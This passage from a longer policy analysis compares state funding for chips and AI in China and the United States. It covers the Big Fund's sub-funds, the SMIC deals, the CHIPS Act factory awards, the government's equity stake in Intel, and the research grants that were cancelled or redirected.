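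Guotou Jixin has also joined a group that bought a foreign supplier. 券商中国's *利好来袭，国家大基金行动曝光，涉及A股半导体大牛股* (2026), a report by a Chinese financial news outlet, traces the chain of holding companies. In 2025 Fortune Precision Equipment, a Chinese maker of parts for chipmaking machines, and its co-investors put ¥2.17 billion into an investment vehicle. The vehicle borrowed another ¥1 billion from a bank and took control of Compart, a Singapore-based company that makes the parts that feed gases into chipmaking machines. Compart has more than 70 percent of the world market for one type of flow block. Guotou Jixin appeared among the vehicle's shareholders in July 2026, but it is unclear how much it paid. Fortune Precision told investors that foreign companies had long monopolised the core technology. Buying one of those companies is a quicker way to end dependence on them than building a rival, as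 long as the seller's government allows it.

Another sub-fund, Huaxin Dingxin, runs the track for advanced packaging and design blocks (ready-made pieces of circuit that chip designers license). By August 2026 it had disclosed two deals on this track. It paid ¥300 million for 31.58 percent of Tiansui Xinyuan, which designs image-processing circuits for car cameras and displays. It also took 18 percent of Anhui Juhe Microelectronics, which packages chiplets (small chips combined into one larger processor). Of the two companies, only Juhe does work that bears directly on AI accelerators.

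The last track is for AI computing chips. Its investments include YunSilicon, whose chips carry data between processors and across data-centre networks, and Beijing Aijieko Xin, which designs general-purpose accelerators. TsingMicro designs chips that do arithmetic inside the memory, partly so that phones and other devices can run language models. TrendForce gives no amounts for these investments.

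In March 2026 DIGITIMES reported that the Big Fund had backed Galbot, which makes humanoid robots and fits none of the tracks, in a $362 million deal. That figure may be the size of the whole funding round rather than the fund's share.

The two deals for which ijiwei gives prices, ¥450 million and ¥300 million, total 0.2 percent of Phase III's capital, which is too little to show how the fund divides its spending.

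### The two SMIC deals

SMIC announced two deals on December 29, 2025, and only one brought in new money. The other concerned SMIC North, a Beijing subsidiary that makes chips on older processes, from 28 to 65 nanometres. SMIC owned 51 percent of it and offered new shares in itself for the other 49 percent, which belonged to five shareholders, including Phase I of the Big Fund and a Beijing chip fund. Yicai's *SMIC Gets First Regulatory Nod for Largest M&A in China's Wafer Foundry* (2026) reports that the Shanghai Stock Exchange's review committee approved the plan in May 2026. The next month, according to Cao (2026), SMIC issued 547 million shares worth ¥40.6 billion, and the Big Fund became its third-largest shareholder.

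In this deal, the fund exchanged an old stake in a subsidiary for a stake in the parent, and no money left the treasury. Adding the ¥40.6 billion to China's chip spending would therefore count old money twice, as it would with the American stake in Intel. Cao reads the deal as a sign that Beijing still relies on the fund's financial strength to expand the industry, but that is hard to reconcile with a swap that involved no new money.

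Both sides had ordinary commercial reasons. TrendForce's *SMIC Announced Two Massive Capital Investment* (2026) explains that by 2025 SMIC North had written off most of the cost of its older machines, so its profits were rising quickly. They nearly tripled in 2024, to ¥1.68 billion. SMIC wanted all of that profit to cover the heavy early costs of its newer factories, and it paid a high price for it, valuing the whole subsidiary at about ¥83 billion, or nearly 50 times its 2024 profit. Minsheng Securities, a brokerage cited by Caixin (2025), noted that Phase I of the fund had passed its normal period for recovering its investments and needed to withdraw state capital and reinvest it. The fund could do that far more easily by selling shares in a listed company than by selling a 49 percent stake in SMIC North.

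In the other deal, which did involve cash, SMIC and several state funds agreed to put $7.78 billion into SMIC South, the subsidiary for processes of 14 nanometres and below. Phase III joined as a new shareholder. Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, notes in *SMIC to expand 7nm capacity* (2026) that SMIC South also runs the 7-nanometre process.

Phase III is paying an estimated $1.8 billion (¥13 billion) for its stake in SMIC Southern, almost 30 times what it committed to Piotech Jianke. Zhitong Finance's *SMIC Southern's registered capital will increase to US$10.077.3 billion* (2025) appears to list that stake at 8.361 percent, or about $843 million of the $10.08 billion in registered capital. The estimate multiplies this by roughly 2.17, because investors paid $7.78 billion for $3.58 billion of new registered capital.

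Phase II's 14.885 percent on the same list works out at almost exactly $1.5 billion of registered capital, the same size as its largest investment, in SMIC. Phase II most likely put that money into SMIC South years before and added nothing in December. If so, the Big Fund's largest investment with a known price, in both its second and third phases, was in the same leading-edge factory company.

TrendForce lists the six big state banks among the new investors, but neither Zhitong Finance nor Trivium China mentions them. The banks are shareholders of Phase III, so TrendForce probably counted the fund and its owners as separate investors.

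While new money went into SMIC South, the older phases were selling. Caixin's *China's 'Big Fund' Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (2026) describes a series of sales as the early investments reached the end of their terms. China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* lists holdings including Anlogic, a chip designer that expected to lose at least ¥230 million in 2025. The fund also planned to sell up to 3 percent of a Shanghai silicon wafer maker, of which it held 15.49 percent. Wafers are a material, and materials are supposed to be a Phase III priority, so that sale seems more likely to reflect an ageing fund cashing in than a judgement about what China lacks.

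### Adding up the disclosed sums

TrendForce reported in August 2026 that Phase III was turning away from mature chip factories. But two months later, Yicai's *华虹宏力旗下无锡三期半导体公司增资至41.7亿美元 国家大基金三期旗下基金等入股* (2026) reported that Huaxin Dingxin, the sub-fund for packaging and design blocks, had taken a 15 percent stake in a new Hua Hong factory company in Wuxi with registered capital of $4.17 billion. The factory is due to start production by December 2027 and will make 55,000 wafers a month using specialty processes, which usually means power chips, controllers and sensors made on older production lines.

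ChinaTechNews' *Wuxi Pours 6 Billion Yuan into Massive Huahong Chip Expansion* (2026) reports that Wuxi's investment vehicle is paying $834 million for a 20 percent stake. That equals 20 percent of the registered capital, so the investors don't seem to be paying a premium. At that price, Phase III's 15 percent should cost about $625 million, or ¥4.2 billion. Chinese shareholders may pay in registered capital over several years, so Phase III may have committed this sum without having paid it yet.

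The count should also include Primarius, a design-software company that was buying two smaller chip-design firms. A Phase III platform put ¥950 million into it in August 2026, according to Eastmoney's *9.5亿元！大基金三期投资平台重金入局概伦电子* (2026). Bidding set the share price 39 percent above the floor, which suggests that other investors also wanted the shares and that public money displaced some of theirs.

Excluding Galbot, Phase III's known investments total about ¥17 billion in chip factories and ¥1.7 billion in tools, design software and design blocks. About three quarters of the factory money went to the leading edge. These figures are not a reliable guide to the fund's true mix, because they cover only about 5 percent of Phase III's capital and the amounts for big factory deals are easier to find than those for small deals.

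Guotou Jixin's capital, however, is evidence of a planned shift towards tools. Its ¥71 billion is 21 percent of Phase III, whereas equipment and materials together got about 2 percent of Phase I. Even if the sub-fund invests only half of its capital, that would still be a large increase. So far, though, the shift is mostly in how the fund has divided its capital and much less in what it has spent.

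### Money outside the Big Fund

The government set up the national AI industry fund in January 2025 with about ¥60 billion. Nearly all of that money came from Phase III, so it is already part of the ¥344 billion.

The national venture capital guidance fund is separate. China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) reports that three regional funds, for the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Hong Kong, had finished registering by late December 2025, each with over ¥50 billion. Together they are larger than Phase I was. But they are meant for technology companies in general, and a registered fund has not necessarily invested anything, so it is not yet known how much of the money will reach AI or chips.

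Officials have also been asking state-owned companies for "patient capital", meaning investment that can wait many years for a return. In July 2026 the Communist Party's main theoretical journal ran commentaries on it three days in a row, according to *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds* (Feng, 2026). That same week China Life, a state-owned company and the country's largest life insurer, announced a ¥5 billion chip fund. China Life will provide ¥4.999 billion and a partner will add a token amount, according to *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy* (Li, 2026). So far China Life has only announced the money. Feng reports that it is meant for chip designers and other companies with strong technology and research of their own.

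*China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund* (Cao, 2026) describes another fund, with ¥3.91 billion, in which private companies supply more of the patient capital. A subsidiary of the memory company CXMT holds 30 percent, a Guangdong trust company 29.4 percent, a Shanghai state fund 20 percent, an Alibaba affiliate 10.2 percent and the toolmaker AMEC 7.7 percent. CXMT, which the Big Fund helped to build, has thus become an investor in other chip companies.

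Local state money is hard to add up. In Shanghai, for example, the same yuan can be counted in the city's total, in a fund's total and in a company's share capital. The city's third chip fund grew from ¥500 million to ¥6 billion in early 2026, according to TrendForce's *Shanghai IC Fund III Reportedly Expands 11-Fold to RMB 6B* (2026), and ¥4.5 billion of the increase came from another Shanghai state fund. The second chip fund owns 11 percent of SMIC South. A city company also runs three funds that invest in other funds. Shanghai Observer's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026) reports that these three have invested about ¥41 billion and drawn in nearly ¥200 billion of "social capital", some of it probably from other state bodies.

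In their latest round, Shanghai's funds of funds plan to put ¥1.57 billion into AI, ¥1.4 billion into chips and ¥1.74 billion into biomedicine. The AI money is for models, robots, AI for science and applications, and the chip money is for memory, AI chips, components and materials, equipment and packaging. Shanghai is treating models and chips as roughly equal needs, while the national funds clearly favour chips. The city already has SMIC South and many chip companies, so it may see less need to build more.

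State investors have also backed DeepSeek, China's best-known AI developer, though late. The company first raised outside funding in June 2026, taking in more than $7 billion, with the founder putting in a controlling share and Tencent and the battery maker CATL as the leading backers (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). In October it raised nearly $16 billion from investors that included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions (The Information, *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*). Tencent and CATL had already shown that private money was available. If private investors would have filled the October round as well, the state money displaced private money almost entirely. A state institution might still want the shares for the return or for some influence over the company.

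Computing power and electricity hardly appear in any of these funds. Local governments support them through measures such as vouchers that cover part of a start-up's bill for rented computing and cheaper power for data centres that run on Chinese chips. This support comes out of local budgets and electricity tariffs, and there is no reliable national total. The small role of computing power and electricity in the funds therefore doesn't show that Beijing is unconcerned about them, though it probably does worry less about them than about chips.

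The government's plan for electronics manufacturing in 2026–30, published in September 2026, lists priorities but not how much it will spend on them. Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026) reports that "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" comes first among the plan's measures for basic industry. The plan covers processors, memory, both mature and leading-edge manufacturing, packaging, equipment, materials and design software, as well as AI clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. This list is too broad to show which of these the government considers the bottleneck. In the same article, Zhang Xiaorong, the head of a Beijing research institute, named lithography machines, design software and high-end materials as the pain points and advanced manufacturing as the widest gap.

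### Why the priorities changed

The timing supports export controls as the explanation. Washington imposed broad controls in October 2022, and Phase III was the first phase to raise its money afterwards. But the fund had another shock that year, when investigators began targeting its executives in July. According to China Policy, Lu Jun, the fund's former president, and Ding Wenwu, its former general manager, are still awaiting trial.

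However, the corruption cases and the controls should have had different effects, and the cases probably do more to explain how Phase III invests than what it invests in. A fund that had just lost its leaders to a corruption inquiry would be expected to invest more slowly and cautiously and to split its money between managers, and Phase III has done all of this. But a scandal gives a fund no reason to favour deposition machines over factories, and caution doesn't explain why the first disclosed deal went to a company with ¥1.1 million in revenue.

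Poor results may also have changed China's priorities. Lee mentions poor investment choices in Phase II, and All About Industries calls the fund's earlier approach a scattergun strategy. The Standard reports that China's leaders were frustrated by years of failure to replace American circuitry. These failures could reasonably lead a government to concentrate on a few weak points, but the controls gave China its reason to choose tools.

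The controls affect what Chinese factories buy as well as what officials fund. When a factory could buy a proven American or Japanese machine, it had little reason to risk a production line on a domestic one. Once it can't, domestic toolmakers get orders, and they improve by running their machines in a real factory. An analyst Lim interviewed in 2024 expected the controls to push Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers. Public money for toolmakers therefore achieves more than it did in 2014, when they had few buyers.

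Private investors are also putting money into chip tools. Fortune Precision's shares had risen 395 percent in 2026 by the start of July, but later fell by more than half from that peak. The company attributes its profits to strong global demand for chips. If private investors keep paying such prices, the government may find it harder than expected to spend its ¥71 billion for tools usefully.

The ¥13 billion for SMIC South is the most serious problem for the view that Beijing sees tools as the bottleneck. TrendForce describes the company's expansion as tightly constrained by equipment, and if tools were strictly the bottleneck, more cash for the factory would achieve little. Officials may think that money can still get more chips out of the machines SMIC already has, by paying engineers to raise the share of working chips on each wafer. Or they may regard the factory as the customer that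 domestic toolmakers need. Equipment is the largest cost of a leading-edge factory, so some of the money will reach toolmakers anyway, and funding for factories and funding for tools overlap more than a table makes it look.

To the extent that state investment in mature factories and memory has declined, the reason is that more state money would largely displace private money. SMIC North makes a good profit, and CXMT and YMTC can raise money on the capital markets. Wuxi and Phase III are nonetheless paying for another specialty factory. The city probably just wants the plant. Phase III's reason is less clear, but habit may be part of it.

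On balance, the controls are the best explanation for the new interest in tools, and they suggest that officials worry more about depending on foreign suppliers than about a shortage of machines. Factories elsewhere can buy most of the machines that Phase III is meant to help China make. China wanted to make its own tools before the controls, but the controls made this urgent and showed officials where being cut off would hurt most. It will be clearer how much dependence worries them once Guotou Jixin has either spent its ¥71 billion on tools or bought into factories too, as Huaxin Dingxin has.

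The table groups AI chip designers with AI firms because none of the eight categories is meant for chip designers. It groups design blocks with design software. The yuan figures for SMIC South and Hua Hong are estimates based on the shareholdings.

| Category | Big Fund, Phases I and II | Big Fund, Phase III | Other public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic fabs | $1.5 billion for SMIC (Phase II), probably for SMIC South | About ¥13 billion for SMIC South, committed | Shanghai funds' stakes in SMIC South |
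| Memory | Stakes in YMTC (12 and 11.4 percent) and CXMT (8.7 percent) | No direct stake disclosed | Part of Shanghai's planned ¥1.4 billion for chips |
| Mature-chip fabs | SMIC North and Hua Hong, within the 60–70 percent of Phase I for manufacturing | About ¥4.2 billion for Hua Hong in Wuxi, committed | $834 million from Wuxi for the same factory |
| Tools, materials and design software | About 1 percent each of Phase I for equipment and materials | ¥71 billion set aside; ¥1.7 billion in disclosed deals, including design blocks | Part of Shanghai's chip money |
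| Packaging and optical links | JCET and Tongfu | 18 percent of Juhe; YunSilicon; amounts unknown | Part of Shanghai's chip money |
| Data centres and electricity | None disclosed | None disclosed | Local computing vouchers and cheaper power; no national total |
| Models, AI firms, research and talent | Some chip designers, such as Anlogic | About ¥60 billion set aside through the national AI fund; TsingMicro, Aijieko Xin and Galbot | State investors in DeepSeek; ¥1.57 billion planned by Shanghai |
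| Safety, evaluation and security | None disclosed | None disclosed | None among the funds described above |

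## What has the United States paid for?

American funding is easier to count than China's because the Commerce Department publishes the recipient, amount and purpose of each award. Until January 2025, the department put most of its factory money into leading-edge logic chips. Since then, it has signed only a few smaller factory awards, cancelled most of its research programme and begun taking shares in the companies it funds.

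### The factory awards

Congress passed the CHIPS Act in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Members had worried over the previous year about Chinese competition, the supply of chips for weapons and import problems during the pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service. America's share of global chip manufacturing capacity had fallen from about 37 percent in 1990 to about 10 percent in 2022. Congress told the Commerce Department to give priority to projects that would fill gaps in the domestic supply of many kinds of chips, old and new. Congress was mainly concerned about dependence on foreign factories, and AI was a minor consideration at most.

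By January 2025 the department had signed final awards with 19 companies. The amounts below, in millions of dollars, are the most each company can receive in direct funding. They come from *The CHIPS Program Office Vision for Success* by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the department that runs the programme.

| Category | Awards ($ million) | Total | Share |
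|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic fabs | Intel 7,865; TSMC 6,565; Samsung 4,745 | 19,175 | 63% |
| Memory | Micron 6,165; SK hynix 458 | 6,623 | 22% |
| Mature-chip fabs | Texas Instruments 1,610; GlobalFoundries 1,575; Polar 123; HP 53; BAE Systems 35.5; Rocket Lab 23.9 | 3,420 | 11% |
| Tools, materials and design software | GlobalWafers 406; Hemlock 325; Entegris 77; Corning 32; Edwards Vacuum 18 | 858 | 3% |
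| Packaging and optical links | Amkor 407; Infinera 93; Absolics 75 | 575 | 2% |
| All 19 companies | | 30,651 | |

Samsung's award is the hardest to classify. It pays for two leading-edge factories and a research factory in Taylor, Texas, and for an expansion in Austin. The chips will range from leading-edge to mature, and NIST doesn't break down the $4.745 billion. If a quarter of it went to older processes in Austin, the leading-edge share would fall to 59 percent and the mature share would rise to 15 percent.

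SK hynix is building a plant in Indiana that will package HBM, so its award could equally count as packaging. Counting it there would lower memory's share to 20 percent and raise the share for packaging and optical links to 3 percent. GlobalFoundries will also spend part of its award on packaging. The Congressional Research Service puts the share for leading-edge logic at about 59 percent, memory at 20 percent and older chips at 10 percent. Its memory figure matches Micron's award alone, so it probably counts SK hynix elsewhere.

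A few of the smaller awards have almost nothing to do with AI. Rocket Lab makes solar cells for spacecraft. BAE Systems makes chips for the armed forces in a New Hampshire plant that the Defense Department has designated a trusted supplier. The BAE award is consistent with a defence motive.

The table leaves out loans. TSMC can also borrow $5 billion and SK hynix $500 million. Goldberg and colleagues would count those loans at full value, which would raise the leading-edge share to 67 percent.

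The 63 percent is weak evidence that officials saw logic factories as the tightest limit on AI, because the department paid a similar fraction of the cost of most large projects, whatever they made. Its award covers about 9 percent of planned investment for Intel and Texas Instruments, 10 percent for TSMC, 12 percent for GlobalFoundries and SK hynix, and 13 percent for Samsung. Micron's 5 percent is lower, but its plan runs for two decades. The spending mix therefore mostly reflects which projects are expensive. TSMC's three Phoenix factories were to cost more than $65 billion, while SK hynix's packaging plant and research centre will cost $3.87 billion. Officials did choose which applications to accept, so the mix also partly reflects their priorities.

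### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's Phoenix project is the best test of how much difference the subsidy made, because the company could have kept building in Taiwan. TSMC announced its second Phoenix factory in December 2022 and planned to start production there in 2026. In January 2024, with no award yet, it delayed production by at least a year, citing uncertainty about the subsidy as one reason. By December 2025, the press was reporting that TSMC had moved mass production up from 2028 to 2027. An executive attributed the change to "AI-related demand from our customers."

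The federal grant has also fallen from 10 percent of TSMC's planned American investment to 4 percent, because the company raised its plans from $65 billion to $165 billion while its direct funding stayed at about $6.6 billion. TSMC evidently didn't need a bigger grant to plan another $100 billion of spending. The 35 percent tax credit, the threat of tariffs and orders from AI companies are plausible reasons for the increase. But the grant may have mattered most at the start. A company that has already trained workers and brought in suppliers can add a factory more cheaply than one building its first, so the early subsidy could have helped make the later expansion possible.

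In July 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Phoenix factory from 2024 to 2025 because it couldn't find enough workers who knew how to install chipmaking equipment, a shortage the grant did little to relieve. It wanted to bring workers from Taiwan, but Arizona's construction unions objected. They settled in December 2023, when TSMC reportedly agreed to support a training programme and the unions accepted that some specialists would come from abroad. The Congressional Research Service reports that 13 of the 19 companies received a total of $293 million for training, about 1 percent of the awards. The semiconductor industry's trade association expects 67,000 American chip jobs to go unfilled by 2030. A government looking for the bottleneck that was cheapest to relieve might have spent more on workers or issued more visas.

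Officials consider displacement when they set the size of an award, taking into account the tax credit a company will receive and the profit it can expect. Since 2023 they have also run a separate competition for makers of materials and equipment. According to GAO, the competition's criteria include how much a project needs the subsidy to be viable in the United States. GAO lists no such criterion for chip factories. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that federal funding of "4% or less" of a project's value seemed more appropriate. TSMC and Micron have since reached that level by promising to invest more, and no company has publicly given up part of its award to do so.

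### Factory awards since 2025

The Trump administration has added a little over $1 billion to the factory awards, none of it for leading-edge logic. Micron received another $275 million for its plant in Manassas, Virginia. According to NIST's *CHIPS Program Office Awards*, the plant will make an older type of DRAM for cars and industry, using a process that Micron now runs in Taiwan. The award supports memory production, but not production of HBM.

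Five new companies received $765 million. USA Rare Earth won $277 million for a mine and magnet plants, Crucible Metals $210 million for a metal refinery in Tennessee, and Vulcan Elements $50 million for magnets. Bosch won $225 million to make silicon-carbide power chips in California, and Powerex $3 million to package power chips. Minerals, metals and magnets therefore account for 70 percent of the new companies' money. The concern there is almost certainly dependence on China, which dominates the supply of rare-earth magnets and gained leverage from it in the 2025 dispute over design software. These magnets are far more important for motors and aircraft than for AI models.

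These awards bring the total to $31.7 billion for 24 companies, about 89 percent of the money available for factories. Leading-edge logic's share has fallen from 63 to 61 percent, and the share for tools and materials has risen from 3 to 4 percent. Ten companies still have only preliminary agreements, worth roughly $1.3 billion in total. More than half of that is for Wolfspeed, which makes silicon-carbide wafers and chips. Another of the ten, Coherent, makes lasers and other optical parts on indium phosphide. Electronics360's *Memory, optics, packaging* (2026) includes Coherent's $50 million among awards the department made in June, but NIST still lists it as proposed.

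### The stake in Intel

By April 2026 Intel had received its entire factory award of $7.865 billion, or 60 percent of all the money the department had paid out. All other companies together had received about $5.2 billion, roughly 22 percent of what the department had promised them. Intel hadn't finished its projects sooner than the others, but in August 2025 the department amended its agreement with Intel to treat them as complete once the company had spent the amount of the award on eligible costs, which it had already done. Ranking Washington's priorities by payments would therefore mostly measure the effect of this amendment.

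The same agreement gave the government its 9.9 percent stake, or 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each. According to Intel's announcement, $5.7 billion of the price came from grants for factories that the department had awarded but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a separate programme for military chips. Intel had already received $2.2 billion in grants, and the government gave up its right to reclaim that money or to share in the profits from the projects it funded. The government has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. According to GAO, the shares were worth about $44.6 billion by mid-July 2026, five times what the government had paid.

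One clause in the deal suggests that officials wanted an American company to own leading-edge chip factories. If Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51 percent, the government may buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share. At July's price of about $103, the government would pay about a fifth of the market price, at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. The Congressional Research Service reports that Intel's finance chief described the conversion into equity as a way to discourage the company from selling its factories. TSMC and Samsung were already building leading-edge plants in the United States, so a shortage of factories doesn't explain the clause.

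The money hasn't solved Intel's other problem, finding customers. In February 2025 the company postponed opening its Ohio factory from 2026 to 2030, citing market demand, and that July it said it might cancel the plant if it couldn't find more customers. It was still building the plant in June 2026. A government that wanted more AI chips as soon as possible would probably have tied further payments to output, as the milestones roughly did before officials removed them.

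### The research money

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the department committed $1.4 billion of its $11 billion research budget to advanced packaging. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Announces $1.4 Billion in Final Awards* lists $100 million each for Absolics (glass bases for chip packages), Applied Materials (silicon bases) and Arizona State University (packaging on whole wafers and panels). The other $1.1 billion went to Natcast, a non-profit that the administration had chosen to run the national chip research centre. Natcast was to operate a pilot packaging line in Arizona where companies could test new methods before using them at full scale.

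Very little of this survives. In August 2025 the department told Natcast that its creation had violated federal law and that the agreement was void. Natcast had been due to receive $7.4 billion, almost certainly including the $1.1 billion for packaging. It laid off its staff and closed the next month, which ended plans for an $825 million centre in New York where companies could have used EUV machines for research. The department also ended a $285 million institute for computer simulations of chip factories, and in April 2026 it terminated one of the $100 million packaging awards. These three cancellations add up to the $7.8 billion that GAO reports. Another packaging winner stopped work after completing milestones between May 2025 and February 2026 without being paid. In July 2026, officials were still deciding what to do with the two remaining awards.

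The department had spent only $506.8 million of the $11 billion by then, most of it on NIST's own laboratories. Outside award winners had received $16.1 million, not counting $64.1 million in costs from closing Natcast. GAO estimates that the department lost at least two years of planning time when the plan changed.

Since September 2025 the department has accepted proposals under a new call. Under the April 2026 version (NIST, 2026), applicants may have to hand over shares, warrants, licences to their inventions or part of their revenue. That month the department also began allowing awards that invest in a company without funding a particular research project. The table shows the deals announced since then, along with xLight's, which came from a separate request for proposals. Only the final awards are commitments, because the department still has to check and approve the companies that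 hold letters of intent.

| Company | Up to ($ million) | Status | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| SandboxAQ | 500 | Final | Using AI to find new chipmaking materials |
| I-Pulse | 250 | Final | Silicon-carbide chips for harsh environments |
| xLight | 150 | Final | A new light source for EUV machines |
| GlobalFoundries | 375 | Final, September 2026 | A factory for quantum chips |
| D-Wave, PsiQuantum, Quantinuum, Rigetti | 100 each | Final, September 2026 | Quantum computers |
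| Diraq | 38 | Final, November 2026 | Quantum computers |
| IBM | 1,000 | Letter, May 2026 | A factory for quantum chips |
| Atom Computing, Infleqtion | 100 each | Letter, May 2026 | Quantum computers |
| GlobalFoundries | 300 | Letter, July 2026 | Optical links beside AI processors |
| Kepler | 245 | Letter, July 2026 | New memory for AI |
| Multibeam | 140 | Letter, July 2026 | Stacking and connecting chips |
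| Extropic | 75 | Letter, July 2026 | Low-energy chips that use random thermal noise to compute |
| Thintronics | 50 | Letter, July 2026 | Insulating layers for chip packages |
| OBSIDIA | 34 | Letter, July 2026 | Detecting counterfeit chips |
| Aeluma | 30 | Letter, July 2026 | Materials for optical parts |
| Helion | 175 | Letter, October 2026 | Power chips for fusion machines |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | 85 | Letter, October 2026 | Electronics for fusion machines |
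| Vertical Semiconductor | 73 | Letter, October 2026 | Power chips for advanced computing |
| Sibelco | 56 | Letter, October 2026 | High-purity quartz |

The quantum deals began as nine letters of intent worth $2.013 billion, described in NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 9 Companies*. Five became contracts on September 8, worth $775 million in total, according to Hsiao's *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached* (2026). The sixth, for Diraq, followed on November 24, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026). The letters for IBM, Atom Computing and Infleqtion, worth $1.2 billion, don't appear to have become final awards yet. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* (2026) describes the July letters, and Evertiq's *US to provide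 up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026) describes the October ones.

### Is the new money aimed at AI's weak points?

Cytera argues that it is, and welcomes the change. The July deals pay for the parts of an AI system where data gets held up between memory, processors and other machines, and Cytera thinks these parts matter as much as making transistors smaller. The amount is small for this industry, but most of it goes to small and mid-sized companies, which struggle to raise private money for an unproven technology. Public money can cover some of that early risk and leave the rest to investors. On this view, the United States should hold a few positions that nobody else can easily replace and rely on allies for the rest, rather than try to copy Taiwan's factories.

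The July list fits this argument well. Packaging and optical links, counting Thintronics and Aeluma, would get $520 million, or 60 percent of the money, and memory would get 28 percent. In its announcement, the department says that GlobalFoundries' money should bring optical links forward by two to three years, and it presents the whole round as support for AI and advanced computing.

Cytera's case looks weaker once the rest of the research money is counted. The deals in the table total $4.2 billion, of which quantum computing gets 48 percent and the whole July round gets 21 percent. Quantum computers aren't part of the route from a chip design to a trained model, though they might one day help design materials. Some of the quantum money supports techniques that AI hardware could use. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with PsiQuantum* (2026) mentions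 packaging for optical parts that loses very little light, and NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with GlobalFoundries* (2026) mentions advanced packaging. These overlaps are probably a small part of the $2 billion for quantum computing.

Packaging also has less federal research money than it did before the change of policy. The department committed $1.4 billion to it in January 2025, and all that remains is two unresolved $100 million awards and letters worth $190 million to Multibeam and Thintronics. A government that saw packaging as a bottleneck for AI would be unlikely to give up a pilot line and replace it with a fraction of the funding, unless it thought Natcast was a bad way to spend the money. Officials may have thought so, since they raised legal objections to Natcast in particular. But GAO found that they had no detailed plan for replacing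 the packaging programme when they began to change it, which suggests that packaging wasn't their main concern.

Fusion companies would receive two thirds of the October round, which Lutnick presented as support for domestic energy and power. But fusion machines won't supply much power for years. Only Vertical Semiconductor's $73 million addresses a problem data centres have now, which is getting electricity from the building's supply to the processors without wasting much of it.

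The change also came with a new president, new people in charge, a new form of award, and a new legal view of who may run the research. That makes it weaker evidence than the best case in Section 2, where one fund's priorities shifted while nothing else about it changed. The full list looks more like a government backing several technologies it considers strategic, including AI hardware, than one focused on AI's computing bottlenecks. Electronics360 describes the department as methodically assembling the pieces to remove those bottlenecks, which is a fair description of the July round.

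Some of the July deals may also reflect dependence on foreign suppliers rather than a shortage. Thintronics says that a single foreign company supplies about 98 percent of the world market for the insulating film used in advanced chip packages. That would be a reason to pay for an American supplier even if the foreign company could fill every order.

### Should the state own shares?

The department now takes a minority stake in each company it funds under the new research call, and it has started to do so in some factory awards. USA Rare Earth gave the department shares worth as much as the direct funding it received, plus warrants worth about $302 million for its loan, so on paper the company received no gift. This makes the department's choices harder to interpret, because a government that buys shares at full value is investing as well as subsidising. Officials say they want a return for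 taxpayers, and the Intel shares have given them a very large one. The department may have seen some quantum companies as good investments whether or not the country lacked what they make.

Todd Young, a Republican senator from Indiana who drafted the basis of the CHIPS Act, objected after the Intel deal that the law was never meant to let the government take a major stake in Intel or any other big company (Nazzaro, 2026, *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*). The text of the act partly supports him, because Congress provided for direct funding, loans and loan guarantees for factories but did not list ownership. Intel warned investors that the courts, Congress or the administration could later undo the arrangement.

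The objection is weaker for the small research companies. Congress told the department to set up an investment fund for the national research centre, partly to support start-ups, and an investment fund would normally buy shares. A stake in xLight, a start-up with an unproven light source, fits that purpose fairly well. Stakes in IBM's quantum business and GlobalFoundries fit it less well, since neither company is a start-up. Congress also wanted the department to create the fund in partnership with the private sector, but officials told GAO in May 2026 that they had not yet involved private companies and had no timeline for doing so. Each of the seven July deals gives the state a stake, and the department has not said when it would sell, although Cytera praises the July money for avoiding permanent state ownership.

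### Why so little for data centres?

None of the CHIPS Act money pays for data centres, but this doesn't show that Washington thinks they are plentiful, because private companies are building them very quickly. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together reported more than $300 billion of capital spending for 2025, much of it for data centres and the chips inside them. That is about ten times the $31.7 billion the department has awarded for factories since 2022. If the government had spent that $31.7 billion on data centres in 2025, it would have added at most about a tenth to the four companies' spending. The increase would probably have been much smaller, because displacement is close to its maximum here and the companies would have cut some of their own spending.

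The government's other actions reveal more about its beliefs than its spending does. In July 2025 the Energy Department named four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, where it wanted private companies to build AI data centres and power plants. Land and permission to build cost the Treasury little, and companies can't easily get either elsewhere, so the offer suggests that officials thought sites and power were harder to get than capital.

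Energy loans are a less clear case. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent Constellation Energy $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft had agreed more than a year earlier to buy the electricity, and Constellation had already decided to go ahead. The loan probably made the project cheaper, but much of it seems to have replaced money Constellation could have borrowed from banks.

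The government has also promised money for using AI in research. In July 2026 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that federal agencies would spend $5 billion on it. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that the money will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies and will pay for research grants, data sets and facilities. It is the first budget for the Genesis Mission, a White House effort to promote American dominance in AI. But federal research funding as a whole is due to fall in 2027, and lawmakers at the same hearing asked about nearly $1 billion in held-up National Science Foundation grants. At least part of the $5 billion therefore looks like existing science money with a new purpose. Moving money within a shrinking budget is still some evidence that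 the government prioritizes AI for science, because other researchers lose funding.

### Japan's $550 billion

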